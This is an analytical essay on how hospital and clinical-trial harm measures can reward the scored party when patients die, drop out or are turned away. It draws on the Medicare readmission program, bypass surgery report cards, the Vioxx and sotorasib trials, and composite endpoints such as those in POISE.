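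The mix of patients in hospital also changed. According to MedPAC, heart failure admissions per head fell by 14% between 2010 and 2016, apparently because doctors were treating milder cases without admitting them. The patients still admitted were sicker. MedPAC's raw death rate for heart failure rose between 2008 and 2016, while its risk-adjusted rate fell from 13.6% to 9.4%, so whether care appears to have improved depends on the adjustment. MedPAC also criticises the adjustment in the 115,245-patient study, which implied that the later patients were healthier, although they were older than the earlier ones and nearly twice as likely to be discharged to a hospice.

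The economist Atul Gupta, who is not the Gupta of the heart failure study, avoided some of these problems by comparing hospitals. Penn LDI's *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Increase or Decrease Mortality?* explains the method. Gupta used patient and hospital data from 2006 and 2007 to predict which hospitals had the most reason to fear a penalty, then checked whether their results diverged from those of other hospitals. Heart attack deaths within 30 days fell by about 0.45 points, and there was no meaningful effect for heart failure or pneumonia. Hospice use and the treatment of milder cases at home should affect both groups of hospitals, so this comparison deserves more weight than the national trends. It would miss any harm the program did equally at all hospitals. The program probably didn't cause most of the rise in heart failure deaths, but it may have contributed slightly.

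### How much of the fall could be deaths

In the 115,245-patient study, 14 more patients per 1,000 died within 30 days and 16 fewer were readmitted. Even if all the extra deaths were real, whatever caused them, they could account for at most 14 of the 16 fewer readmissions.

The deaths would reach that limit only if all 14 patients died before returning and would otherwise have returned within the month. If each had the ordinary 20% chance of returning, the deaths explain about 3 of the 16. If each was twice as likely as other patients to return, the deaths explain between 5 and 6. Some of the 14 probably did return before they died and so count as readmissions, which lowers the figure further.

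Khera's data put a tighter limit on how much of the fall in readmissions deaths could explain. After 2010, heart failure readmissions fell by 0.060 points a month, while deaths after discharge rose by 0.007. Even if every extra death had prevented a readmission, deaths would account for less than an eighth of the fall. The timing doesn't fit either, because deaths had been rising since 2007 and readmissions didn't start to fall until 2010. In MedPAC's raw figures, heart attack readmissions fell the most of the three conditions, by 3.0 points from 2010 to 2016, and deaths can't explain any of that fall because heart attack deaths were also falling.

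Over a full year, however, the share of patients readmitted in the 115,245-patient study fell by only 0.9 points, from 57.2% to 56.3%, while the share who died rose by 5.0 points. The extra deaths would explain the whole fall if just under one in five of them came before a readmission that would otherwise have happened. More patients die before they can be readmitted when the window is longer, so a program based on one-year readmissions would have been far easier for hospitals to satisfy through patient deaths than the 30-day version.

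### Turning patients away

A hospital can also lower its readmission rate by not admitting sick patients who come back. Doctors can treat them in the emergency department and send them home, or keep them in a bed "under observation", which Medicare doesn't class as an admission. The program counts neither as a readmission. Unlike patients who have died, these patients may still need hospital care.

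For the conditions in the program, MedPAC found that readmissions fell by 2.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2016, while observation stays rose by 1.0 and emergency visits rose by 2.0. The share of patients who came back in any of these three ways rose by 0.3 points, so patients were returning to hospital about as often as before, but fewer of their returns counted as readmissions.

MedPAC doesn't think the program caused the growth in observation and emergency visits. These visits grew about as much for conditions the program didn't cover, and also among people who hadn't recently been in hospital. Medicare's auditors were challenging short admissions at the time, which gave hospitals a separate reason to use observation beds. MedPAC adds that many patients would rather avoid a hospital stay if they can do as well without one.

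In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), Atul Gupta attributes two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to hospitals' responses to the penalty, and about half of that effect to better care. In the working-paper version, the other mechanism is a change in which patients hospitals admit. If those estimates are about right, changed admission decisions lowered the readmission rate far more than deaths could have. These changes were not obviously harmful overall, since heart attack deaths fell at the hospitals under most pressure. But a readmission rate does not distinguish a patient who stays well from one who returns and spends the night on a trolley without being admitted.

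### Rankings with the dead put back in

The program could penalise the wrong hospitals even if it caused no deaths. A hospital that is good at keeping frail patients alive will discharge more of them, and some will be readmitted. Glance, Li and Dick (2017), in *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint*, use the term "death bonus" for the advantage a worse hospital gets because patients who die can't be readmitted.

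They ranked New York State hospitals on 344,565 admissions for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, first on readmissions alone and then on a combined measure that counted a death in hospital the same as a readmission. They had no data on deaths after discharge. They counted readmissions within 7 days so that deaths and readmissions would be about equally common, as they are when both are counted over 30 days.

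| Rating on readmissions alone | Better than average with death counted | Average | Worse than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than average | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 23 | 130 | 11 |
| Worse than average | 0 | 5 | 19 |

About a fifth of the hospitals changed category, though none went from the best group to the worst. Hospitals differed more on the combined measure than on readmissions, so more of them stood out as better or worse than average. Some of the category changes therefore have little to do with the death bonus.

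Papanicolas (2020), in *Is mortality readmissions bias a concern for readmission rates*, counted readmission as the only harm, whereas Glance and colleagues had treated each death as a failure in its own right. Using about 2.4 million Medicare admissions, Papanicolas estimated how likely the patients who died would have been to be readmitted if they had lived. Adding those estimates changed the likely penalty status of 9% of hospitals, and no type of hospital gained or lost more than the rest. Papanicolas judged the bias to be small, because few patients with these conditions die.

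The error can be larger when the disease is deadlier. Haneuse and colleagues studied 17,685 Californians who left hospital with a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. More than half died within 90 days, and more than a third died without being readmitted, which counts as a good result in a standard readmission analysis. Of 264 hospitals, 69 did better than expected on readmissions and worse than expected on deaths, and 80 did the reverse. Pancreatic cancer isn't in the program, so no hospital lost money over these figures.

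The program is expanding to include sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that is often fatal. The 2025 payment rule added patients with private Medicare Advantage plans to the readmission measures and shortened the measurement period from three years to two, but didn't change how the measures treat death. According to the American Hospital Association, the 2026 rule adds readmissions after sepsis and gives hospitals an extra year before the measure affects their payments. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) describes updates to the mortality measures, but these remain separate from the readmission rate. A patient who is discharged after sepsis and dies at home within 30 days will count as someone who didn't need to come back. Papanicolas's reassurance depended on low mortality, so it may not apply to sepsis.

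### Surgeons who can choose their patients

Hospitals in the readmissions program have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. Surgeons have more choice about whom they treat, and the best-studied case of exclusion comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing death rates after coronary bypass operations in 1990, first for hospitals and soon for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Deaths raise these rates, but surgeons can lower them by declining to operate on high-risk patients.

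Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the temptation to turn away very ill patients by comparing the deaths among each surgeon's patients with the number a model predicts. Suppose a surgeon has 100 ordinary patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, and 10 very ill ones. Based on their records, the model gives the ill patients a 10% risk each, so it predicts 3 deaths in total. But the surgeon can see that they are frail in ways the records leave out, and that their real risk is 15%. Operating on everyone will lead to 3.5 deaths on average, 17% more than predicted. If the surgeon turns the ten away, the average falls to 2, which matches the prediction for the remaining patients. If the records captured the full risk, refusing the ill patients would not improve the surgeon's result on average, although a surgeon afraid of one unlucky year might still do it.

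The temptation therefore depends on how much the doctor knows that the model doesn't, which for readmissions is a great deal. Given one patient who was readmitted and one who wasn't, Glance's model correctly identified the readmitted patient 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Doctors can also lower their risk-adjusted harm rate by recording more illness, because a patient with more diagnoses has a higher expected risk. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in 1995 that the recorded share of New York bypass patients with chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years. MedPAC cites an estimate by Ibrahim and colleagues that about two-thirds of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions came from more severe diagnoses being recorded. Some of those patients really were sicker, and MedPAC notes that the raw rates fell too.

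David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for exclusion in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, using Medicare records from before and after the report cards. They also compared people who had bypass surgery with everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons choose which patients get bypass surgery, but they don't choose the heart attack patients, who are therefore much like a fixed cohort, a group whose membership nobody being scored can change.

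After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier relative to heart attack patients than before, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Surgeons did more bypass operations, but the extra ones went to healthier people. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, as sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals. But costs went up and outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

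Defenders of the report cards also had evidence. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that risk-adjusted mortality after bypass surgery in New York had dropped from 4.17% to 2.45% in three years. That figure covers only people who had the operation, so it can't show what happened to anyone a surgeon refused. Eric Peterson and colleagues provided more direct evidence about refusals in 1998, when they found that elderly New Yorkers had become less likely to leave the state for bypass surgery and more likely to get it after a heart attack. Neither finding suggests that surgeons were turning people away in large numbers.

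But Dranove and colleagues also found more operations, and an average can rise while the sickest patients do worse. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed heart surgeons in Pennsylvania in 1996, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill. Survey answers are weak evidence, but these agree with the change in who had surgery. It is harder to tell whether the refusals harmed patients, because some very ill people are better off without an operation, and a surgeon who had been too eager to operate might have been right to hold back. Dranove's outcome data suggest that many of these patients were worse off as a result, though the data cover only two states and a few years.

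### Modest power and no wish to kill

The doctors in these cases removed patients from the harm rate in ways that a decent doctor can without noticing. Nobody set out to kill patients, and the law, professional training and ordinary decency would have stopped most people who did. Some patients do well in an observation bed, and some are too frail for surgery. A doctor with a penalty in mind only has to decide a few more of the doubtful cases in the way that avoids it, and can give a sound medical reason for each one. An investigator reading the charts one at a time might find nothing wrong. Dranove and colleagues could see the pattern only because they had a list of heart attack patients that the surgeons hadn't drawn up.

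Hospitals also had several ways to improve their scores, including better care, and the worst forms of removal were illegal, repugnant and not very effective over 30 days. Both facts probably limited the damage. An optimizer that had fewer ways to help people, or that could remove them more easily, would face a different choice under the same formula.

The formula can do harm even if no doctor responds to it. Medicare takes money from a hospital that keeps its frailest patients alive long enough to be readmitted, and takes none from a similar hospital where they die first. Over the years, the second hospital can afford more nurses and beds. This effect is probably slight, since total penalties were about 0.3% of Medicare's payments to hospitals in 2018, but it would grow with the size of the penalty.

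## People who leave before the harm is recorded

Medicare can count a readmission at almost any hospital because it pays the bill. Researchers running a clinical trial usually have no such record. When a patient moves abroad or stops answering the phone, the researchers have to censor her data from that point, though she may still come to harm.

Survival analysis includes people who leave a study early for as long as researchers observed them. Suppose 100 people join a two-year study and 20 are harmed in the first year. At the end of that year, 40 of the other 80 move away. In the second year, 10 of the remaining 40 are harmed. Excluding the people who moved would give a harm rate of 50% (30 of 60), and counting them as unharmed would give 30% (30 of 100). The Kaplan–Meier method uses the share of people under observation who escape harm in each year, which is 80% in the first year and 75%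 in the second. Multiplying the two gives 60%, so the two-year risk of harm is 40%.

That answer is right if the people who moved away faced the same one-in-four risk in the second year as those who stayed. Ten of them would have come to harm, bringing the total to 40. The calculation in effect counts each person who stayed twice, once for herself and once for somebody who left.

Statisticians call this assumption independent censoring. It holds when, at any moment, the people who leave have the same prospects as comparable people who stay. The textbook *Survival Analysis* (2012) distinguishes it from random censoring, a stricter condition under which the people who leave resemble everyone still present, not only those in their own group. Censoring is informative when leaving is a clue to a person's risk, even among people with similar recorded characteristics.

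### Twenty-five missing people

If 40 of 100 people will suffer a harm, but 25 of those 40 leave before anyone records it, the evaluator sees 15 harms among the 75 who stay. The recorded rate is 20%, half the true rate of 40%.

The evaluator could not detect this problem from the records alone. Suppose a safer group of 100 in which only 20 people will suffer the harm, and the 25 who leave are a fair sample, with five heading for harm and 20 not. The records would again contain 15 harms, 60 unharmed people and 25 blanks, but for this group a rate of 20% would be correct. Because the two sets of records are identical, the evaluator would need other information to know which group they came from.

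The evaluator can set limits on the harm rate without assuming anything about the 25 people who left. The rate is 15% if none of them were harmed and 40% if all of them were, so the true rate must be within that range. In this example it is 40%, because all 25 were going to be harmed.

### Rofecoxib and the 14-day limit

Rofecoxib was a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The APPROVe trial tested whether it could stop growths in the bowel from coming back, and also monitored heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports on 1,287 people assigned to rofecoxib and 1,299 to placebo, for three years each. The researchers counted events during treatment and for 14 days after the last dose, so they did not count a heart attack that happened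 two months after someone stopped taking the drug.

Many people stopped early, 410 on rofecoxib and 319 on placebo. The most common reason was a medical problem, and 25 people on rofecoxib stopped because of high blood pressure, compared with only 7 on placebo. If those people were also the most likely to have heart attacks, the trial was failing to follow the patients whom the drug put in most danger. That remains a suspicion, because Bresalier and colleagues found that changes in blood pressure explained hardly any of the extra clots.

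The argument for the 14-day limit holds only if the drug stops doing damage when patients stop taking it, and nobody knew whether it did. If so, a heart attack after the drug has left the body probably has some other cause, and counting many such events would make a real effect harder to detect.

Even with the limit, the trial found nearly twice the risk of clots on rofecoxib, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. The dispute was about when the danger began. Bresalier and colleagues reported that the two groups had similar event rates for the first 18 months. This finding mattered to Merck because some of the thousands of lawsuits it faced came from people who had taken the drug only briefly.

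| Clotting events | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18, with the 14-day limit | 22 | 20 | 1.18 |
| Months 19–36, with the 14-day limit | 24 | 6 | 4.45 |
| Whole trial, with the 14-day limit | 46 | 26 | 1.92 |
| Whole trial and at least a year after stopping | 76 | 46 | 1.7 |

The original figures were already poor evidence that treatment was safe for 18 months. The confidence interval for the relative risk in that period ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so it included a doubling of the risk. The gap between the groups later widened, and about two-thirds of that widening came from a fall in the placebo group's event rate, from 1.13 to 0.38 per 100 patient-years. The rate could have fallen because less healthy people left, but with only six events it could also have fallen by chance.

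In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* withdrew the statement about the first 18 months. The immediate reason was a mistake in describing a statistical test, but the statistician Stephen Lagakos, whom the journal had consulted, raised a deeper problem in an accompanying article. He wrote that premature discontinuations "may have biased" both the curves and the estimate of relative risk, according to HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study*. Physician's First Watch (2006) quotes his conclusion that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe.

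HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short-Term Heart Risk* (2006) describes a letter in which two of the trial's investigators, Robert Bresalier and John Baron, explained that the first analysis had left out events more than two weeks after people stopped the drug. With those events included, the curves began to separate at four to six months, though there were too few early events for statistical significance. Merck continued to defend the 18-month figure.

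The researchers then tried to trace everyone for at least a year after treatment. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), had this follow-up data on heart attacks and strokes for 84% of participants, and on deaths for 95%. It found no substantial change in relative risk over time. The last row of the table comes from MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* and includes events among both people who finished the three years and those who left early. Adding all these events lowered the relative risk slightly. The 14-day limit therefore hadn't hidden the danger of rofecoxib in this trial, though it had supported a false belief about who was safe.

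In Merck's trials of rofecoxib for Alzheimer's disease, the same limit did hide the danger. The published analyses left out events more than 14 days after a patient's last dose. *Under-reporting of cardiovascular events in the rofecoxib Alzheimer disease studies* reanalysed three of the trials, counting every randomised patient whether or not they had stopped the drug, and found that rofecoxib more than tripled confirmed cardiovascular deaths. As Psaty and Kronmal (2008) explain, the trials had gone on following most patients after they stopped, so the company already had records of the missing deaths. In one trial with two groups of almost equal size, 24 patients on rofecoxib and 15 on placebo died during treatment or within 14 days of stopping. Another 17 in the rofecoxib group and 5 in the placebo group died later.

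### Patients who wanted the other drug

In CodeBreaK 200, patients themselves chose to leave, whereas Merck's researchers chose when to stop counting. The trial compared sotorasib, a lung cancer pill made by Amgen, with docetaxel, an older chemotherapy given by infusion. Patients knew which drug they had been assigned, and Amgen had been publicising good early results for sotorasib since before the first patient enrolled.

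The US drug regulator, the FDA (2023), examined the trial for a meeting of its outside cancer advisers. Of the 174 patients assigned to docetaxel, 23 never took it, compared with 2 of the 171 assigned to sotorasib. The docetaxel patients who left were spread over 18 hospitals and clinics, so one careless investigator could not have been responsible. According to the FDA's slides for the meeting, 20 of the 23 left at their own request.

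The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Amgen's analysis included 20 docetaxel patients who had no scan after the first day and so contributed almost nothing to the result. If they were healthier than the patients who stayed on docetaxel, their absence made sotorasib look better against docetaxel than it should have. Cancer in the liver and current smoking both went with worse results in this trial. More of the 20 had cancer in the liver but fewer were current smokers, and neither difference means much in a group this small.

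The FDA found clearer signs of informative censoring among patients who switched drugs. Amgen's analysis also censored 19 people who moved from docetaxel to sotorasib before the central reviewers had confirmed that their cancer was growing. Their median survival was 24.4 months, compared with 16.2 months for the 27 people who switched after confirmation. Both groups eventually got sotorasib, so the drug is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The 19 were probably healthier to begin with, and their good results on docetaxel would have counted in docetaxel's favour if they had not been censored.

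On Amgen's figures, sotorasib lowered the hazard of progression or death by about a third (hazard ratio 0.66, confidence interval 0.51 to 0.86). The FDA asked how much lower the risk of progression would have to be in the 20 missing patients than in those still in the trial for that result to lose statistical significance. The threshold was 55%, or 50% if the 19 who had switched were included. A difference that large is not absurd, given that the 19 had a 58% lower risk of death after progression than the other switchers. Even at the threshold, the estimate would still favour sotorasib.

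The trial had other problems besides the missing patients. The typical gain was about five weeks, less than the six weeks between scans, and patients on sotorasib lived no longer overall. The advisers voted 10 to 2 that the main result could not be reliably interpreted (Sava, 2023, *FDA's ODAC Votes No for Sotorasib in KRAS G12C-Mutated NSCLC*).

### What the remedies require

The most direct remedy is to keep following everyone, including people who have stopped the treatment. Complete follow-up requires no assumption about why people leave, but researchers have to be able to find them, and the patients have to agree. The APPROVe team followed up more people for deaths than for heart attacks, and a tumour goes unrecorded if nobody scans for it, even when the patient is willing to talk. The FDA recommends asking patients at the start for permission to check whether they are alive, even if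 they later drop out. It also suggests letting patients on the older drug switch to the newer one, so that fewer have a reason to leave. Amgen allowed switching, but only after almost all its patients had enrolled.

When follow-up has failed, researchers can use inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to people who stayed when similar people tended to leave. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in the earlier example are recorded as frail, including all 40 who will suffer the harm. This time, 25 of the frail people leave at random, 20 who will suffer the harm and 5 who won't. Each frail person had a one-in-two chance of staying, so each one who stayed counts twice. The 20 harms among those who stayed count as 40, which gives the correct estimate of 40%.

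Weighting the people who stay to represent those who leave works only if the records contain everything that affects both leaving and harm. Every kind of person must also have some chance of staying, since if a whole group leaves, nobody remains to represent it. When that chance is small, the estimate becomes erratic, because one patient with a 2% chance of staying stands in for 50. The FDA tried weighting in the CodeBreaK 200 trial to see whether switching drugs had hidden an effect on survival, and advised caution because the method relies on strong assumptions. It noted that no adjustment can account for unmeasured influences, such as a patient's knowledge of other treatments or will to live.

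Sensitivity analysis states the guess about the missing people explicitly and then varies it. In the original example, where all 25 leavers were heading for harm, let q be the assumed share of them who suffer it. The overall rate is then (15 + 25q)/100. If q is 20%, as among those who stayed, the rate is 20%. To claim a rate under 30%, researchers have to argue that fewer than 60% of the leavers suffered harm. The hard part is deciding which values of q are believable. Researchers need outside knowledge for that, and they ought to settle the range before they know which values would give the result they want.

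Worst-case bounds avoid choosing a value for q, the harm rate among the missing people, by using the whole range from 0 to 1. They require only a complete list of the people who started and a limit on how much harm each can suffer. Their drawback is that the gap between them equals the share of people missing, so if a quarter are missing, the gap is 25 percentage points whether the study has a hundred people or a million.

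Some trials count everyone who leaves as a failure. *Longitudinal Numbers-Needed-To-Treat (NNT) for Achieving Various Levels of Analgesic Response and Improvement*, a comparison of painkillers for a form of arthritis, gave patients a score of zero improvement from the day they dropped out. The common alternative was to carry forward their last score, which would credit a patient who felt better but quit after two weeks because of side effects with another four weeks of relief. Zero is the stricter score for a single drug, but it can make a new drug look better in a comparison. In CodeBreaK 200, which compared the new drug sotorasib with docetaxel, counting leavers as patients whose tumours hadn't shrunk made docetaxel look worse, because far more of its patients left. The worst case for sotorasib would have been to count its leavers as failures and docetaxel's as successes.

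### When the party being scored decides who leaves

The patients in CodeBreaK 200 left for their own reasons, but a clinic that earns a bonus for a low harm rate might want certain patients to leave. Its staff know things that the evaluator's records don't contain, such as who was unsteady on the stairs this morning, and they can make those patients wait longer or be a little less helpful when they call.

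The table uses the same 100 people, of whom 40 will suffer the harm and 50 are flagged as frail. The middle column shows the original example. In the last column, the clinic has driven away all 40 people who will suffer the harm. The calculations assume that leaving doesn't change whether a person comes to harm.

| Method | 25 flagged people leave at random | 25 people heading for harm leave | All 40 heading for harm leave |
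|---|---|---|---|
| Count only those who stay | 27% | 20% | 0% |
| Weight by the chance of staying | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Worst-case bounds | 20–45% | 15–40% | 0–40% |
| Follow everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Weighting gives the right answer when flagged people leave at random, but it becomes less accurate as the clinic chooses more carefully whom to remove. In the last column, only ten flagged people remain, all of them safe, and each counts five times. The evaluator is therefore treating the frail patients who were removed as if they were as healthy as the healthiest ones, who stayed. More detailed records would help, but only until the staff noticed something else that the records left out. Surgeons judged on risk-adjusted death rates could also notice things about their patients that weren't in the records.

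Sensitivity analysis does little better here. It requires the evaluator to assume a limit on how much more likely the leavers were to suffer harm than those who stayed, such as twice as likely. But if the clinic picked the leavers because they were in danger, experience with ordinary dropouts can't justify that limit. The only safe assumption is then the most pessimistic one, which turns the sensitivity analysis into a worst-case bound.

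A clinic scored on the upper bound gains nothing by driving people away. A patient who would be harmed adds one to the count whether she stays or disappears, and losing a safe patient makes the score worse. This holds however much the clinic knows about its patients. It does require the evaluator to have a fixed cohort, because otherwise the clinic could improve its score by refusing to admit risky patients. If people can suffer the harm more than once, the evaluator must also count at least as many harms for each missing person as that person could have suffered.

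Scoring on the upper bound, which counts everyone who leaves as harmed, can be very unfair to an honest clinic. If 1% of patients come to harm and another 10% move house for ordinary reasons, the upper bound is about 11%, mostly because of the moves. In the final APPROVe analysis, about 420 people lacked extended follow-up, while the main combined outcome had occurred in only 93, so the bounds would have been too wide to support any conclusion about the drug. The rule also gives clinics a motive to make leaving difficult, even though some patients have good reason to leave and trial participants have a right to.

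Complete follow-up is fairer, provided the evaluator does the tracing and counts harms that happen elsewhere. It also includes any extra harm people suffer because the clinic drove them out. Even when some people can't be found, tracing the others narrows the bounds. If the evaluator found 20 of the 25 leavers in the original example and all 20 had been harmed, the range would shrink from 15–40% to 35–40%.

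The evaluator also needs control over how the records are read. At an interim check of CodeBreaK 200, sotorasib's advantage was not statistically significant. Amgen noticed that many patients were censored for starting a new treatment, and told the company reading the scans that its reviewers disagreed about whether some cancers had grown. That company re-read scans from 13 patients, all of them on docetaxel, and reclassified 11 as having progressed. After this, the result was significant. Some or all of the new readings may have been correct, but nobody had looked for similar mistakes among the sotorasib patients. The FDA advised Amgen to have every scan read again.

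Even with these measures, a clinic can gain from a patient's death, because a death leaves no missing data for follow-up or the upper bound to account for.

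## Counting death together with the harm

The most direct way to stop a clinic, or any other optimizer, from benefiting when a patient dies is to count the death as a bad outcome too. Trial researchers do this with a composite endpoint, which counts several kinds of event as one outcome. A patient reaches the endpoint "death or heart attack" if she dies, has a heart attack, or both. Heart researchers like composites mainly because counting more events lets them run smaller, cheaper trials. *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 114 trials with composites and found that 112 included death.

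Counting death together with the harm removes the direct gain from killing in a fixed cohort. A man who was going to have a heart attack counts once whether he has it or somebody kills him first, so killing him leaves the score unchanged, while killing someone who was going to stay well makes it worse. In general, killing a patient can't improve a score if death scores at least as badly as anything that could have happened to that patient alive.

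A death can still lower a count of bad falls plus deaths. A frail patient who would have had two bad falls adds two to the count if she lives, but only one if she dies on the first day. To prevent this, her death must count for more than all the falls she could still have had, which is harder to ensure when a reward adds up harm over many years.

### One death for one heart attack

Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group, and nobody has both a heart attack and a fatal event.

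| | Control | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 60 | 35 |
| Deaths | 20 | 35 |
| Composite, all events equal | 80 | 70 |
| Composite, a death counting as two heart attacks | 100 | 105 |

The composite improves from 80 to 70 even though deaths rise by 75%, from 20 to 35. If a death counts as much as w heart attacks, the control group scores 60 + 20w and the drug group scores 35 + 35w. Lower scores are better, so the drug group does better only if 15w is less than 25, which means a death counts for less than about 1.67 heart attacks.

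The composite is still better than counting heart attacks alone, which would show a fall of 42% instead of 12.5%. An optimizer scored on it gains nothing by killing anyone, but it will favor actions that cause deaths as a side effect if those deaths are fewer than the heart attacks prevented.

Composite outcomes in real trials can have this problem because the less serious events tend to be more common and easier to prevent. In the trials that Ferreira-González and colleagues reviewed, treatment reduced deaths by 8% on average and the least important events, such as mild chest pain, by 33%.

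### Metoprolol before surgery

The POISE trial came close to the pattern in the example. Surgery strains the heart, and doctors hoped that metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, would prevent heart attacks around the time of an operation. *Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2008) reports on 8,351 patients at 190 hospitals. Half took metoprolol and half a placebo, starting a few hours before surgery and continuing for 30 days. The composite combined cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack and non-fatal cardiac arrest.

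| Patients with the event within 30 days | Metoprolol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 244 | 290 |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 152 | 215 |
| Non-fatal cardiac arrest | 21 | 19 |
| Cardiovascular death | 75 | 58 |
| Death from other causes | 54 | 39 |
| Non-fatal stroke | 27 | 14 |

Metoprolol did better than placebo on the trial's main composite measure (hazard ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). But 129 people died on metoprolol and 97 on placebo, an increase of about a third (confidence interval 3% to 74%), and there were 41 strokes, fatal and non-fatal, on metoprolol and 19 on placebo. The composite left out non-fatal strokes and the 15 of the 32 extra deaths that were not cardiovascular. Sepsis or infection was the only cause of death significantly more common on metoprolol. Devereaux and colleagues suggest that the drug, by keeping the pulse slow, may have masked an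 early sign of infection and delayed treatment.

A composite that counts only some causes of death therefore leaves an optimizer free to cause other kinds of death. In POISE, however, metoprolol still does slightly better than placebo when the composite includes every death and every non-fatal stroke, if all events count equally. The totals are 329 events on metoprolol and 345 on placebo (some patients had more than one). Metoprolol does worse once a death counts for more than 1.5 heart attacks. Even that threshold favors metoprolol, because it treats a stroke as no worse than a heart attack. Only about a third of the patients with non-fatal heart attacks had symptoms, whereas more than half of those with non-fatal strokes needed help with everyday activities or were incapacitated.

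The extra deaths can't explain much of the fall in heart attacks, because heart attack rates in the two groups diverged within a few days of surgery and death rates only from about day 10. Metoprolol apparently prevented heart attacks but killed people in some other way. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of pooled trials of this class of drug, reports the same pattern, with one heart attack prevented for every 72 surgical patients treated and one death caused for every 214, or about three heart attacks prevented per death.

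Devereaux and colleagues reported the deaths in their abstract and concluded that patients were unlikely to accept the risks. An optimizer scored only on the composite outcome would have given metoprolol to every patient.

### What readers miss

*Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials* (Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues, 2010) examined 40 trials with composite outcomes published in 2008. In 28, the components were not of similar importance, usually because the composite combined death with admission to hospital. In 16, the treatment had a significant effect on the composite but not on its most important component, which was nearly always death. The abstracts of 11 of those 16 trials wrongly implied that the benefit extended to that component.

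Silva, Conceição and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of bias attributable to composite outcome in clinical trials*, compared the effect on the composite with the effect on death in 91 more recent trials. In 23 trials, the two effects differed by more than chance would easily explain, and in six of those they pointed in opposite directions. Only six of the 91 reports mentioned any discrepancy. In a trial of colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug, for patients with acute heart disease, 24 people on the drug and 38 on placebo had an event counted in the composite, but 8 died on the drug and 1 on placebo. In most of the six trials with opposite effects, so few people died that the difference in deaths could be due to chance. These six trials are therefore better evidence that a composite can mislead than that the treatments caused deaths.

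Most heart trials also analyse only the time to each patient's first event, so a death after a hospital stay isn't counted. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024), in *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, give the example of EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of the drug empagliflozin for heart failure. Its main analysis ignored 148 of the 463 cardiovascular deaths because those patients had already been in hospital for heart failure. Reed and Gouda (2025), in *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, point out that a patient who goes into hospital at three months counts as worse off than one who dies later. A clinic judged this way could switch patients who had already been in hospital to cheaper and deadlier care without worsening its score.

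### Counting good days

Some trials count the days in a fixed period, often a year, that a patient spends alive and at home. This measure is called days alive and out of hospital. Killing a patient can never raise it, because every day after death counts as zero. But the number of days lost depends on when the patient dies. A patient who dies 30 days before the end of the year loses 30 days, the same as one who spends 30 days in hospital and recovers. Reed and Gouda doubt that many patients would see those as equal. Killing a patient who would have spent the rest of the year in hospital doesn't change the count.

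Intensive care trials often use ventilator-free days, the number of days out of 28 that a patient is alive and breathing without a machine. A patient who dies within the 28 days scores zero, even if she had been off the ventilator for two weeks. A late death therefore lowers the mean much more than it would if the earlier days counted, but faster recovery among the survivors can still offset extra deaths. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die on the old treatment and the other 80 average 14 ventilator-free days, for an overall mean of 11.2. On a new treatment, 30 of 100 die and the other 70 average 17 days. The mean rises to 11.9, even though 50% more patients have died.

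### Comparing patients in pairs

Analysts can give death a heavier weight than other events, but Pocock and colleagues note that researchers have found it hard to agree on weights. The win ratio, which Wang, Ariti and colleagues (2011) presented in an early form in *The win ratio*, ranks events by seriousness instead. The analyst compares every patient on the new treatment with every patient in the control group, over the time both were under observation. If one died first, the other wins. If neither died, the one who went longer without the next most serious event wins. If neither had that event, the pair is a tie. The win ratio is the number of pairs the new treatment wins divided by the number it loses.

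The heart attack example has 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, pairs. For simplicity, the table treats two patients with the same kind of event as tied, regardless of who had it first.

| What separates the pair | Drug patient wins | Control patient wins |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 19,300 | 34,300 |
| Heart attack | 55,800 | 32,200 |
| Total | 75,100 | 66,500 |

The win ratio is 1.13 in the drug's favour, even though the drug raises deaths by 75%. Within a pair, a death outweighs any number of heart attacks. But most pairs tie on death and are then compared on heart attacks, where the drug wins enough pairs to offset its losses on death. Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023), in *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, object that every win has the same weight, whichever outcome produced it. When events are rare, the result is therefore close to that of a composite with equal weights.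 Here the drug's net lead is 8.6 pairs per thousand, compared with 10 patients per thousand on the composite.

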